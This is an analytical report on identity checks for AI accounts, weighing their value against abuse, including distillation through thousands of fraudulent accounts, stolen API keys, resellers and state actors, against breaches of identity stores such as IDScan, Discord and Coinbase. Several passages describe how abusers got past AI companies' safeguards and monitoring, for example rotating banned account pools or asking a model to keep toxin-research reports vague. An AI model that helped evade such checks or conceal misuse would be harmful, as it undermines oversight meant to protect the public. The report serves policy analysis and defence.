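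AI companies want names for some purposes, such as investigating crime, but a basic anonymous credential gives an investigator only a code like 7F3A. Some designs add threshold opening, in which several trustees must agree before anyone can learn the name behind a code. Cryptography cannot prevent a holder from renting out their phone, and it cannot repair the damage if an issuer approves people who do not exist.

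## How much identity checks help to stop and trace misuse

An anonymous credential cannot be more reliable than the identity check behind it. The case for anonymous credentials, like the case for ordinary ID uploads, therefore depends on identity checks reducing misuse, and the evidence that they do is thin. The best test would compare similar users with and without a check, but no AI company appears to have published such a comparison. The available evidence comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe abusers they have caught, and from older identity rules for companies, banks and websites.

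Threat reports help readers learn how abusers get in and how companies find them, but they are much less useful for measuring deterrence, because someone who gives up when asked for a passport leaves nothing to investigate.

### How Anthropic found the abusers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from Russian espionage to a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they are not a fair sample of misuse. Anthropic does not credit an identity check with exposing the abuser in any of them.

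Anthropic's own monitoring provided the lead in most of the cases whose origin it explains. In May 2026, for example, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus, including its ability to spread and evade the immune system. Investigators then found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. In other cases, outsiders provided the lead. A group that tracks Russia's Wagner mercenaries reported a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender that led Anthropic to a Kenyan operation.

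Abusers often revealed who they were. The people running three Iranian propaganda operations used foreign phone numbers and disguised their location, but they repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. Anthropic could then check these details against public sources.

A verified name would have helped more in a case in Kenya, where Anthropic found one person producing batches of 50 political posts designed to look like the views of ordinary citizens. Anthropic still does not know who that person is. It also could not say which organisation was behind an account in China that drafted specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon. An identity record might have given investigators a lead in both cases, but by then Anthropic had found the misuse and closed the accounts.

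### Copying campaigns before and after the checks

The largest abuses by volume involve distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic objects to rivals doing it covertly with Claude, because the rivals gain abilities that were expensive to develop and their copies may lack Claude's safeguards.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic published this in February, two months before it introduced identity checks. OpenAI similarly told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

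Anthropic noticed the campaigns from the pattern of requests, since a single request for careful data analysis looks harmless but tens of thousands of near-identical ones from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. To work out who was responsible, it compared internet addresses, technical details of the requests and information from other companies. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts, which shared payment methods, to particular researchers. Details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

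So Anthropic could attribute the campaigns without checking anyone's passport. Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it has an interest in them as a competitor and as a supporter of limits on chip exports to China. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba, which Anthropic later accused of an even larger campaign, did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

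An identity check on every new account would have made the copying more expensive, but might not have stopped it. If each document could open only one account, the three companies would have needed about 24,000 documents. If a borrowed identity cost $50, the total would be $1.2 million, which might ruin a small fraud ring but which a large technology company could afford.

Anthropic's actual checks cover far fewer people, and copying continued after they began in April 2026, including the largest campaign Anthropic has measured. Lawfare reported Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In its September report, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July. The periods overlap, so the totals cannot be added.

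Abusers could evidently still replace accounts quickly. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba soon moved its traffic to another. This does not prove that identity checks failed, since most accounts never faced one and nobody knows how large the campaign would have been without them.

A company could check the identities of only its heaviest users, as NVIDIA has proposed. The table gives the average number of exchanges per account each day, calculated from Anthropic's figures, to show how well that might work.

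| Campaign in 2026 | Period | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | More than 25,000 | 28.8 million | About 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | One day | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 850 |
| Zhipu | Ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | About 13 |
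| Moonshot, requests passed on from its own customers | Ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

A limit of 100 exchanges a day would have caught many of Zhipu's accounts, and many of Alibaba's on its busiest day. It would have missed most of Moonshot's, which averaged fewer requests than many office workers make. The accounts' true totals may be higher, because resellers often mix copying with other customers' requests. But a group with enough accounts can keep each one below almost any limit, so the company has to recognise that the accounts are connected.

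### What the figures since April can show

The most useful number would be how many accounts failed an identity check. Anthropic says it bans flagged accounts that fail, but it has not published the number.

Even that number might not show how much identity checks prevent misuse. If Anthropic already has good evidence that an account is fraudulent, it can ban the account without asking for a passport. The check may then do more to help innocent customers keep accounts that the system flagged by mistake than to prevent misuse.

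Anthropic's published ban totals cover the period before the checks. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025. For the second half, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* gives 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals, citing Anthropic's figures. Bans therefore more than doubled before identity checks could have affected them. A later rise or fall might come from growth in users, better detection or a new wave of fraud, so it would not by itself show whether the checks worked.

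Anthropic does not treat a successful identity check as proof of good behaviour, and tells users that it may still ban a verified account for repeated policy violations, creation in an unsupported location, or use by someone under 18.

### When the account belongs to someone else

In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and related organisations, gaining access to at least 14 of them. The hacker ran the whole month-long campaign on stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use a customer's account. Verification would have led investigators to the customers whose keys were stolen, and investigators would still have needed technical evidence to find the hacker.

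Resellers cause a similar problem. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. In about an hour, one of them used it to draft a complete grant application for research on how orthopoxviruses (the family that includes smallpox) evade the immune system. If Anthropic had verified the reseller, it would have known whom to ban but not who was studying the virus. Requiring resellers to check their own customers could help identify such users, but a reseller whose business depends on evading Anthropic's rules is unlikely to comply.

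Criminals can also obtain accounts that have passed a genuine identity check. One Russian-speaking group that Anthropic investigated got through checks at other companies, in some cases by tricking real people into completing them. Requiring a live selfie gives little protection in those cases, because the person taking it is the real owner of the identity.

Some abusers are real businesses that would pass a business check without faking their identity. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, and a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections to a technology company in Istanbul. Verification could have made it easier to identify these companies and keep them out after a ban, but it probably would not have stopped them from signing up.

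A company's ownership is harder to check than its registration. Anthropic said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from restricted countries were gaining access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. It later reported that MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. A check of the shell company's name and registration number could succeed without revealing MiniMax's involvement.

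### How easily can someone buy an anonymous company?

International standards require firms that set up companies for clients to find out who the real owners are. *Global Shell Games*, a 2014 book by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, describes a field experiment that tested whether firms do this. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted a company that nobody could trace to them, and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries.

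The researchers randomly chose which version of the email each firm received, so differences in the replies could show the effect of the wording. Some emails came from a customer who looked low-risk, while others suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international rules, and some offered extra money for secrecy.

Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more likely to comply. Offering extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

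The experiment measured whether firms asked for identification, so it cannot show how often a careful check fails. Some countries have also tightened their rules since then. But the results are a reason to doubt any AI company's business check that relies on registration details, because a registration number can be genuine even if nobody has identified the owner. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, cloud companies would ask about owners directly, which would help only if they checked the answers.

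AI companies also earn revenue from the customers they are supposed to reject, as the company-formation firms did. Anthropic gave up some revenue by excluding Chinese-controlled companies, so AI companies do not always put revenue first. Outside inspections would be better evidence than AI companies' own assurances, and regulators could test these companies the way the researchers tested the company-formation firms.

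Banking's much older identity checks give supporters little more encouragement, since authorities still seize only a tiny fraction of criminal money.

### South Korea's real-name rule

In July 2007, South Korea began requiring people to verify their identity before posting on websites with more than 300,000 daily visitors, to reduce online abuse. In 2009, the government lowered the threshold to 100,000. Users could still post under a nickname, but the website could find out who they were, usually from a national registration number.

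This resembles an identity check on an AI account, where the company knows the user's name but the public does not. The communications regulator's figures showed that the share of abusive comments fell by only one or two percentage points, from roughly one in seven. It should have fallen sharply if people behave better simply because a company could identify them.

In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and encrypted registration numbers. The real-name rule had given websites a reason to collect registration numbers, although many had collected them before the rule.

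The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012. It found no evidence that illegal posts had fallen meaningfully, and noted that users had moved to foreign websites. It concluded that the benefit did not justify the restriction on free speech.

South Korea's experience is the closest available test of whether being identifiable deters casual misconduct, and the effect was small. This result is not decisive for AI, partly because the figures compare periods before and after the rule, so other changes could have affected them. Someone asking for help with a computer attack may also think harder about getting caught than someone posting a rude comment, since many such comments are impulsive and unlikely to lead to a police visit. The users who left for foreign websites are a closer parallel, because a person who dislikes an AI company's check can often use another model.

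### Vetted access

The best results in the threat reports involve models that Anthropic offers only to approved customers. Among the cases in its September report, Anthropic found no misuse of Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, including attempts to copy them. A criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

Vetting probably helped, but so did other safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public and had an almost equally clean record. Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities but gave up because the model's safeguards made the results worse. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had also been available for only part of the period.

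Anthropic's biology cases provide a stronger argument for vetting, because they show the limits of monitoring. One researcher used Claude to redesign toxins for a national research programme, and asked it to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic's classifiers mostly did not interfere. The company had designed them to stop novices from making known biological weapons, not to judge experts' intentions. Anthropic concluded that the most advanced biological abilities should be available only through programmes for trusted users.

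Checking passports would help little in such a case. The scientists worked on real research projects, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm. A company would need to know which institution employed them, what the project was for and who supervised it.

### Rare abusers and false alarms

Vetting also works better than universal screening, which can flag more innocent users than malicious ones when few users are malicious. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 10 million users are malicious, and its screen flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The screen would flag 900 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones.

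- The screen flags 900 of the 1,000 malicious users.
- It also flags 9,999 of the 9,999,000 honest users.
- The share of flags that are correct is 900 ÷ (900 + 9,999), or about 8%.

About 11 out of every 12 people the screen flags are honest, even though it sounds accurate. Catching every malicious user would raise the share of correct flags to only about 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%, so reducing false alarms matters much more.

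Now suppose the company uses the original screen on 10,000 applicants for a powerful hacking model, of whom 100 are malicious. The screen would correctly flag 90 people and wrongly flag about 10, so 90% of its flags would be right. Its flags are right more often here only because malicious people make up 1% of the applicants, compared with 0.01% of all users.

A malicious person can have a genuine passport, so an identity check does not screen for malice. But a company can use one to decide which users flagged by another screen keep their accounts. In the example with 10 million users, suppose the company asks everyone it flags for an ID, and 5% of the honest users flagged cannot or will not provide one. About 500 honest users would lose their accounts, while any of the 900 malicious users with acceptable documents could stay.

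Watchlist screening has an even lower success rate in practice. *the watchers, pt. 2* (Celeste, 2026) published emails from Rick Song, the chief executive of Persona, who had contacted Celeste, a security researcher, after she found the company's code exposed online. Song wrote that more than 99% of matches against watchlists and lists of politically exposed persons (officials and others whose positions create a risk of bribery) were false. Twenty watchlist entries caused more than 40% of false matches.

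The numbers cover Persona's customers in general, so they are not an error rate for OpenAI or Anthropic. Song said that OpenAI did not use the lists of politically exposed persons and its watchlist service compared only names, birth dates and countries. Celeste could not verify this. A false match does not always lead to rejection, because staff can investigate and clear the person. But Song acknowledged that a match can keep someone from opening a financial account until the company resolves it, and that the same person often faces the problem again at the next company.

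Persona offers some customers a way to reduce these errors. If the person consents, its software can compare their face with public pictures of the listed person and dismiss a false match. This could spare many people a delay, but it requires processing more sensitive data to correct a screening error. Song said that OpenAI did not use this feature.

A watchlist also cannot identify a first-time abuser, because nobody has put that person on a list yet. AI companies may still need to screen names to comply with sanctions law, but screening is a weak way to find people who will misuse a model.

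### Which abusers an identity check would affect

Supporters expect identity checks to work best on casual abusers, who have something to lose. The threat reports cannot confirm this because they focus on unusual cases, and South Korea's experience suggests the effect could be small. Checks made only after a user has been flagged, like many of Anthropic's, also come too late to deter a first attempt.

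Identity checks are more useful against repeat offenders. One man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news for rural voters. Under a rule of one account per person, like OpenAI's, he would have needed documents from 28 other people. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts of the platform behind the chikungunya request, but its operator was back within days and was soon using subscriptions registered to new identities. Anthropic does not say whether those accounts had passed a document check. If they had not, checking every new account might have slowed the operator's return. But if they had, the argument that checks hinder repeat offenders, which is the strongest one for them, would look weaker.

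Identity checks mainly raise costs for an organised group. Such a group can buy accounts, hire people or set up a company, but it must pay for each identity it uses up. This matters most when the AI company can recognise related accounts and close them together, since the group must then replace all of them at once. If the AI company closes them one by one, the group can treat new identities as an ordinary business expense. A group that uses stolen API keys avoids even that expense, so customers need to protect their keys as well.

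States are the hardest to stop, because a government can issue a genuine passport in a false name. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in September 2025, before it introduced identity checks. A check would be unlikely to keep out such a group. But some people who work for a state lack a spy's resources. Anthropic also found a city police unit in China using Claude to monitor politically sensitive incidents. An officer there might not have had a false passport, and a check showing where the officer lived could have led Anthropic to close the account. The unit would then have had to do without Claude or find a reseller.

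## How identity stores are breached from outside and from within

Identity checks slow only some abusers, so it matters how often thieves steal the records the checks create. Nobody knows how many identity stores exist, so nobody can say what share of them are breached each year. The public evidence consists of individual cases, many of which came to light only because a journalist or researcher found the data or because the thieves asked for money.

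Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how differently these losses can start. None involved an AI company, but three involved the kinds of document that AI companies now ask for.

### IDScan

Car-rental desks, entertainment venues and cannabis shops check driving licences with scanners and software from IDScan, a Louisiana vendor. On 31 August 2026 a source alerted the security journalist Brian Krebs (2026) to Nexus, a new dark-web service selling scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian licences. The seller had posted Krebs's own licence as a free sample.

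The scan of Krebs's licence was timestamped on a day in June 2025 when he had flown to a family funeral. More than a dozen friends and relatives let him search for their licences. Nine of the licences were on sale, and all nine owners had travelled on or close to the dates shown. Krebs first suspected airport security, but he had shown a passport there. His mother's scan was timestamped seconds apart from his, and both had handed their licences to the same Hertz clerk. Zach Edwards, a privacy researcher, had not rented a car, but a cannabis shop in Las Vegas had scanned his licence. IDScan had advertised both Hertz and the shop's owner as customers, and its equipment takes infrared and ultraviolet pictures like those on sale.

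The FBI opened an investigation on 1 September, the day Krebs published, and Nexus went offline soon afterwards. The security newsletter Risky Business pointed out that the people behind Nexus do not claim to have deleted anything.

IDScan learned of the theft from outsiders, including the FBI. In its *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026), it says the intrusion lasted from 4 April to 2 September and affected only one product, VeriScan. Smalley reported in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (2026) that the company had posted the notice with an instruction to search engines not to list it.

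IDScan has not explained how the intruder got in. After the theft, it restricted or shut down some of its APIs, the connections through which customers' software reaches its cloud, according to its filing with the attorney general of Illinois (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). The seller had also claimed "persistent access" to the vendor and its customers, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Investigating Possible Exposure of Millions of American IDs* (2026). Both details would fit an intruder who used a customer's login, but neither proves it.

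The seller and the company disagree about how long the theft lasted. The seller claimed to have been copying data for over a year. Krebs's scan from June 2025 is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it, because IDScan keeps records by default and an intruder who arrived in April 2026 could have found the old scan still there. Edwards's scan dated from August 2026, so the intruder was evidently taking new scans as well as old ones. Nexus added nearly 400,000 licences in one day, more than half of what IDScan would scan in a day at its advertised rate of 21 million checks a month.

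Accounts also differ on the number of victims. Krebs ran a blank search on Nexus and got about 11.5 million pages of roughly 15 results each, or about 170 million documents, which matches the seller's total for documents of all kinds. IDScan's preliminary estimate is 13 to 15 million people, and *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) reports a filing that lists 13 million. IDScan has not seen all the stolen data and has not explained how it reached its estimate.

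Both sides could be right if Nexus counted records and IDScan counted people. Each person would then have ten to twelve records on average, which is plausible for a regular at a cannabis shop but not for someone who rents a car once a year. For now, it is safest to say that thieves took the details of at least 13 million people, and possibly many more.

IDScan's notice lists names, contact details, birth dates and document numbers, but it does not mention the images Nexus was selling. The infrared and ultraviolet images show security features that most people never see, and a forger could use them as a template for a fake licence that fools a scanner. AI companies' checks rely on ordinary photographs, so the plain front and back views would be more useful against those checks, though not enough on their own.

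### The setting that kept everything

The intruder found so much data because IDScan's customers had kept it, often without choosing to. IDScan's *How can I control what visitor data is collected and retained?* explains that new accounts collect every field and keep every record unless an administrator changes the settings. Instructions for an older version, *Collect All Customer Information/Personally Identifiable Information (PII) Indefinitely*, describe the same default.

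Administrators can set IDScan's system to delete records after a period of eight hours to a year. Krebs (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, that customers on the cheapest plan could not change the default. According to IDScan's current instructions, automatic deletion is available on every plan.

By default, IDScan's software deletes images of US military identity cards, because federal law restricts copying them. Nexus nevertheless advertised military cards. Those images may have come from organisations with legal authority to copy such cards, which IDScan says usually switch the deletion off.

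Vendors and their customers also have reasons to keep scans. IDScan tells customers that demographic data from licences can be valuable for marketing. It has also claimed that its models were "trained on hundreds of millions" of documents, and editors at SANS, a security training organisation, asked where it got them.

IDScan is not unusual. Krebs cites a survey of 26 vendors by The Industry Group, which tracks companies that make check-in kiosks and ID scanners. Ten of the vendors published nothing about how long they keep images of identity documents. Craig Keefner, an analyst at the group, blames the law as well as the vendors. Illinois, for example, makes cannabis shops scan every customer's ID but sets no deadline for deleting the scan.

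On 23 November, six members of Congress from both parties wrote to IDScan and four other vendors, including Persona, about the breach. They asked each company how it collects, stores and shares data, whether it sells any, and whether it had suffered a breach involving government IDs in the past year. Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues press ID verification companies on data privacy practices* (2026) quotes passages in which the lawmakers also urged the companies to collect less data and delete it sooner.

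Persona declined to comment on the lawmakers' letter (Otto, 2026, *Bipartisan lawmakers press ID verification companies on Nexus breach*). A full answer would be useful to Claude users, because Anthropic has not told them how long Persona keeps their images, but the letter cannot force the companies to reply. Canada's privacy commissioner has gone further and opened a formal investigation into IDScan's security and its notices to victims (Smalley, 2026, *Canadian regulator opens probe of IDScan for allegedly violating data privacy laws*).

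### Discord

In September 2025, attackers broke into an outside customer-support service that handled ID photos for Discord from users appealing decisions about their age. Discord announced the breach on 3 October and said five days later that about 70,000 users might have had ID photos exposed, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. The attackers also took names, email addresses, billing details and messages to the support team.

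The attackers claimed to have taken 2,185,151 photos. That would average about 31 photos each for 70,000 people, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or count something else. Thieves who want a ransom have a reason to exaggerate, and a company in Discord's position has a reason to count narrowly.

The entry point is also in dispute. The research project Vx-Underground linked the theft to a wider campaign against companies that use Zendesk, a customer-support program. Zendesk replied that its systems were not compromised and that the attackers had not used a flaw in its software. Both accounts could be true if the attackers logged in as a support worker. SecurityWeek does not report how long they had access or how Discord noticed them. It notes that Discord had disclosed another breach in May 2023, which came through an outside support agent's ticket queue.

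The Discord case shows a weakness in promises of quick deletion. Software can compare images of a face and a document and then delete both. The people most exposed are those the software misjudges, because an appeal usually needs a person to look at the evidence, which then stays in a support system until somebody deletes it.

An intruder remained in a support system at Sumsub, a specialist identity vendor, for 18 months before anyone noticed, according to *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* (Paganini, 2026). *KYC & Identity Verification Breach Tracker* (Frigo, 2026) traces the entry to an outside ticketing platform in July 2024. Frigo co-founded a competing vendor, so he has an interest in publicising its rivals' failures.

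Anthropic's arrangement should be safer than Discord's because staff who review appeals on Persona's platform don't have to pass the pictures through a general support system. That protection disappears if a frustrated user emails a passport photo to the support team, or if an employee saves a copy.

### IDMerit

Anyone on the internet could open the largest of the four collections, a database of identity records, without a password. Researchers working with the publication Cybernews found it on 11 November 2025 and linked it to IDMerit, a vendor that serves banks and other financial companies. *Data leak at digital identity verification provider exposes 1 billion records* (Bîzgă, 2026) reports that the database was secured soon after the researchers told the company.

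Cybernews put the number of sensitive records at about a billion, from 26 countries. They included names, addresses, birth dates, phone numbers and national identification numbers, but Bîzgă's list of exposed data does not include pictures of documents or faces. Her country figures add up to only about 850 million, so "a billion" is rounded up substantially. It is unclear how long the database had been open. There is no evidence that criminals copied it, though they routinely run software that searches for unprotected databases.

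IDMerit denies that the data was its own. It told Biometric Update (*IDMerit disputes report of 1B records exposed in unsecured ID verification database*) that it connects to independent data sources and does not own, control or store their data. It said its systems were never compromised and its partners had found no breach of theirs. It also said it had asked the person who reported the problem for evidence and received a demand for money, which it took as a sign of an attempted ransom. Cybernews replied that it had learned of this request only after publishing, and that its own team had confirmed the findings.

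The number of Italian records gives IDMerit's account some support. The database held about 53 million, and Italy has just under 60 million inhabitants. With nearly one record per inhabitant, it looks more like a reference file that a vendor uses to confirm addresses than a list of people who have taken an identity check. But Biometric Update also reported that some records came with logs like those that know-your-customer checks produce, which a reference file would not contain.

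If IDMerit is right, many of the people in the database had probably never heard of the company that held their data. Persona also consults outside sources of this kind. An AI company can tell Persona to delete a passport image, but that doesn't delete the files these sources already hold.

### Coinbase

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed its customer-service agents to copy customer data. The criminals demanded $20 million. Coinbase refused to pay and estimated that repairs and reimbursements would cost between $180 million and $400 million, according to Fortune (2025).

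The agents already had access to the records through their jobs. In its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Coinbase described payments to several contractors or employees in support roles abroad. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the cryptocurrency industry, noted reports that such agents earned less than $5,000 a year. At that salary, a bribe that is small for a criminal group could double an agent's annual income.

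Coinbase called them "rogue" agents, but White puts more of the blame on the company. The filing shows that Coinbase had been dealing with the problem for months. In February, an independent investigator known as zachxbt had publicly warned that Coinbase users were losing tens of millions of dollars a month to scams and that the company was doing little about it.

The agents copied names, addresses, phone numbers, account balances, transaction histories, and images of driving licences and passports. They could not reach passwords or move customers' money. Coinbase's systems showed them only the last four digits of each customer's Social Security number and part of each bank account number, so the criminals did not get the full numbers. But Coinbase had not limited the agents' view of identity documents in the same way, so each image revealed all the details it contained.

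In another insider case, two former employees of Opexus, a software contractor for the US government, stole and destroyed federal documents, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Chair Cassidy Seeks Answers on Opexus Cyber Breach, Calls for More Safeguards*. Prosecutors have charged them. Both had previously hacked federal agencies, so a background check might have kept them out. It would have done little at Coinbase, where agents with no criminal record could have accepted a bribe.

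An insider can also add false records. In Kentucky, prosecutors allege that bribes and kickbacks led officials to unlawfully issue driving licences to many non-citizens, according to the IRS's *Five indicted by federal grand jury for fraud offenses and money laundering*. Such a licence is genuine, so it would pass an AI company's document check.

An insider at an AI company could do more harm than the Coinbase agents did, because a blackmailer would probably pay well for conversations matched to names.

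### How many stores have failed

Opponents of identity checks often cite a count of 88 breaches compiled by Mysterium VPN, which sells software that hides a user's internet address. According to Paganini, the company counted documented incidents since 2011 in which data collected to verify someone's identity or age was breached, exposed or sold. In 41 of the 88, that data included identity documents or biometric data, such as ID scans, selfies and fingerprints.

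Mysterium puts confirmed and researcher-verified losses at 2.15 billion records, and lists another 4.54 billion based on claims by attackers and sellers. It is right to separate the two, but even the smaller total should be treated with caution. Mysterium's timeline includes the exposure of the IDMerit database, whose ownership is disputed and which criminals may never have copied. If Mysterium counted that exposure as verified, it would make up nearly half of the smaller total. The list also includes Persona, whose website code was exposed, which is a different kind of failure from the theft of passports.

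Another VPN company, Surfshark (2026), used a different method and reached a far smaller count of 93.1 million identification document numbers in breaches since 2004. It used publicly available leaked databases, and its partners grouped the records by email address, so the count could miss collections like IDScan's that thieves sell privately. Both companies profit when people worry about their privacy.

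The trend in Mysterium's list is probably more reliable than the totals. The list contains 37 incidents from January 2024 to August 2026, or more than one a month, compared with about one every three months from 2011 to 2023. Identity checks became much more common in the later period, and journalists paid them more attention, so the rise does not show that individual stores have become less secure. The list also doesn't include the total number of stores, and 88 failures would be much more alarming among 500 stores than among 50,000.

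Mysterium's timeline includes five major vendors: AU10TIX, IDMerit, Sumsub, Persona and inVOID. It omits CLEAR, ID.me and Intellicheck, three of the companies that received the lawmakers' letter, so Mysterium overstates its coverage when it says that every major vendor of the current era appears there. The AU10TIX case is still serious, because the company checks identities for TikTok, Uber and X and left an administrator's login details exposed for more than a year.

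Government identity systems have also exposed people's data. In 2026, ANTS, the agency that issues France's identity documents, confirmed a breach that affected 11.7 million people. Argentina's national identity system leaked 45 million records, including ID scans and selfies. A passport office that issued anonymous credentials might therefore store people's documents no more safely than a private vendor.

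### What deletion can and cannot save

Suppose a vendor carries out one million checks a month. The number of records an intruder can take depends on how long the vendor keeps them and how long the intruder stays:

records lost = checks per month × (months kept + months the intruder stays)

An intruder can take the records already in the store and those that arrive afterwards. At a million new records a month, a vendor that deletes records after seven days holds about 230,000 when the intruder arrives, while one that keeps them for 36 months holds 36 million. An intruder who copies new records for five months, as one apparently did at IDScan, gets five million more in either case.

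| Intruder stays | Records kept 7 days | Records kept 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| One day | About 260,000 | About 36 million |
| Five months | About 5.2 million | 41 million |
| 18 months | About 18 million | 54 million |

Quick deletion helps most against an intruder who copies what is there and leaves. It cuts the loss by a factor of nearly 140 in the one-day case and about eight in the five-month case, where almost all the records still stolen are ones that arrive during the intrusion. Over 18 months, the length of the Sumsub intrusion, the same policy would have cut the loss by only two thirds. Real intruders may get less than these figures suggest, because the calculation assumes they can copy the whole store.

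Deleting stored identity documents limits how many an intruder finds on breaking in, but the intruder can still copy new documents as they arrive. Detecting the intruder sooner reduces how many are copied this way, but the only way to eliminate the risk is not to collect the documents.

Both retention periods are realistic. Persona's limits run from seven days to three years, depending on the client. The vendor Veriff also sets a three-year maximum for stored face data, citing an Illinois law. That law requires companies to destroy the data when they no longer need it or three years after the person's last contact, whichever comes first. Three years is therefore the longest the law could allow, and for many checks it would require earlier deletion.

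SheerID, which checks whether shoppers qualify for discounts, lets clients delete uploaded documents after 7, 30, 400 or 730 days. Its *Data retention and privacy settings* advises against the shortest period because early deletion can make it harder to help customers or catch people who abuse offers. AI companies face the same trade-off with bans and investigations, though preventing discount abuse is a weak reason to keep someone's identity document for two years.

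Almost a million passports leaked from identity checks for cannabis shops. In *One Million Passports Leaked Online*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) observed that people had used a high-value document in a low-value system, and that thieves had then broken into that system. Each extra business that copies a passport gives thieves another chance to get it.

### Defences inside the store

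A vendor that must keep some record can use tokenisation, which replaces the document with a code, and store only that code and the result of the check. McConvey (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*, expected the theft to renew debate about whether tokenised records and encrypted vaults should replace stored images. The Industry Group found that vendors already offer tokenised modes but tend to make them hard to find in their documentation or reserve them for more expensive plans. It predicts that vendors will eventually charge customers extra for keeping images instead.

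A tokenised store would have given the IDScan intruder far fewer previously scanned licences. It might not have protected new scans, because someone watching the system could copy a scan before the software replaced it with a token. To prevent that, the scanner or phone has to process the scan itself and send only the result. Arlazarov (2026), in *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC*, argues for similar designs, in which outside companies receive as little data as possible.

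The codes also have to be hard to guess. IDScan lets customers store a hash of each ID number instead of the number itself, though this is off by default. Hashing alone protects short numbers poorly. An eight-digit licence number has only 100 million possibilities, so a thief could hash them all in minutes and look for a match, unless the vendor mixes in a secret the thief does not have.

Encryption protects against someone who copies files without the key. The database Cybernews found reportedly had neither a password nor encryption, and either would have prevented the exposure. But a vendor's software has to decrypt a document before anyone can view it, so encryption does little to stop a bribed agent or an intruder with a customer's login. It works better if the client holds the key and the vendor cannot read the files. A thief would then have to break into both companies, although the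 client could still misuse the key or hand it over.

Access logs record who opened what, and monitoring software can raise an alarm when someone opens too much. But an alarm that looks for sudden surges can miss someone who copies slowly. American Banker's *How hackers stole vendor data on 6 million car buyers* describes a theft from 700Credit, which runs credit checks for car dealers. An attacker sent the company's system millions of guessed reference numbers to pull out other people's records. Staff noticed the surge and shut off the connection within an hour and a half, but the attacker still got about 20% of 700Credit's data, taken between May and October.

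Logs also help a company work out how much data was stolen. IDScan told Illinois that it could not say how many of the state's residents the theft affected. Whittaker noted that the company had not said whether it had the logs to work out the total.

Limiting what support staff can access most directly addresses the kind of bribery seen at Coinbase. A company can let agents open a document only when the customer has an active case, cap how many they open each day, hide fields they don't need, and require a colleague's approval for anything unusual. An agent limited to 50 documents a day would need 1,400 working days to copy 70,000, the number of users in Discord's estimate. A criminal could bribe more agents, but each one would add to the cost and to the chance that somebody reports the offer.

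### Whether specialist vendors are safer

Vendors' defenders reply that without a firm like Persona, many AI companies would check documents themselves, and that a small start-up is unlikely to guard passports as well as a company whose business depends on it. The Discord leak gives this argument some support, since the photos came from a customer-support service. ID.me told Otto that it serves 24 federal agencies and consistently meets the government's security standards. CLEAR said that its members can delete their data at any time and that it does not sell biometric data.

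Pooling the records changes the size of the losses as well as their frequency. Suppose 100 AI companies each keep one million records, and each has a 5% chance of losing them in any year. Together they lose an average of five million records a year, and at least one company has a breach in almost every year. Now suppose one specialist keeps all 100 million records and has only a 1% chance of losing them in any year. The average loss falls to one million records a year and most years have no breach, but a breach exposes all 100 million records.

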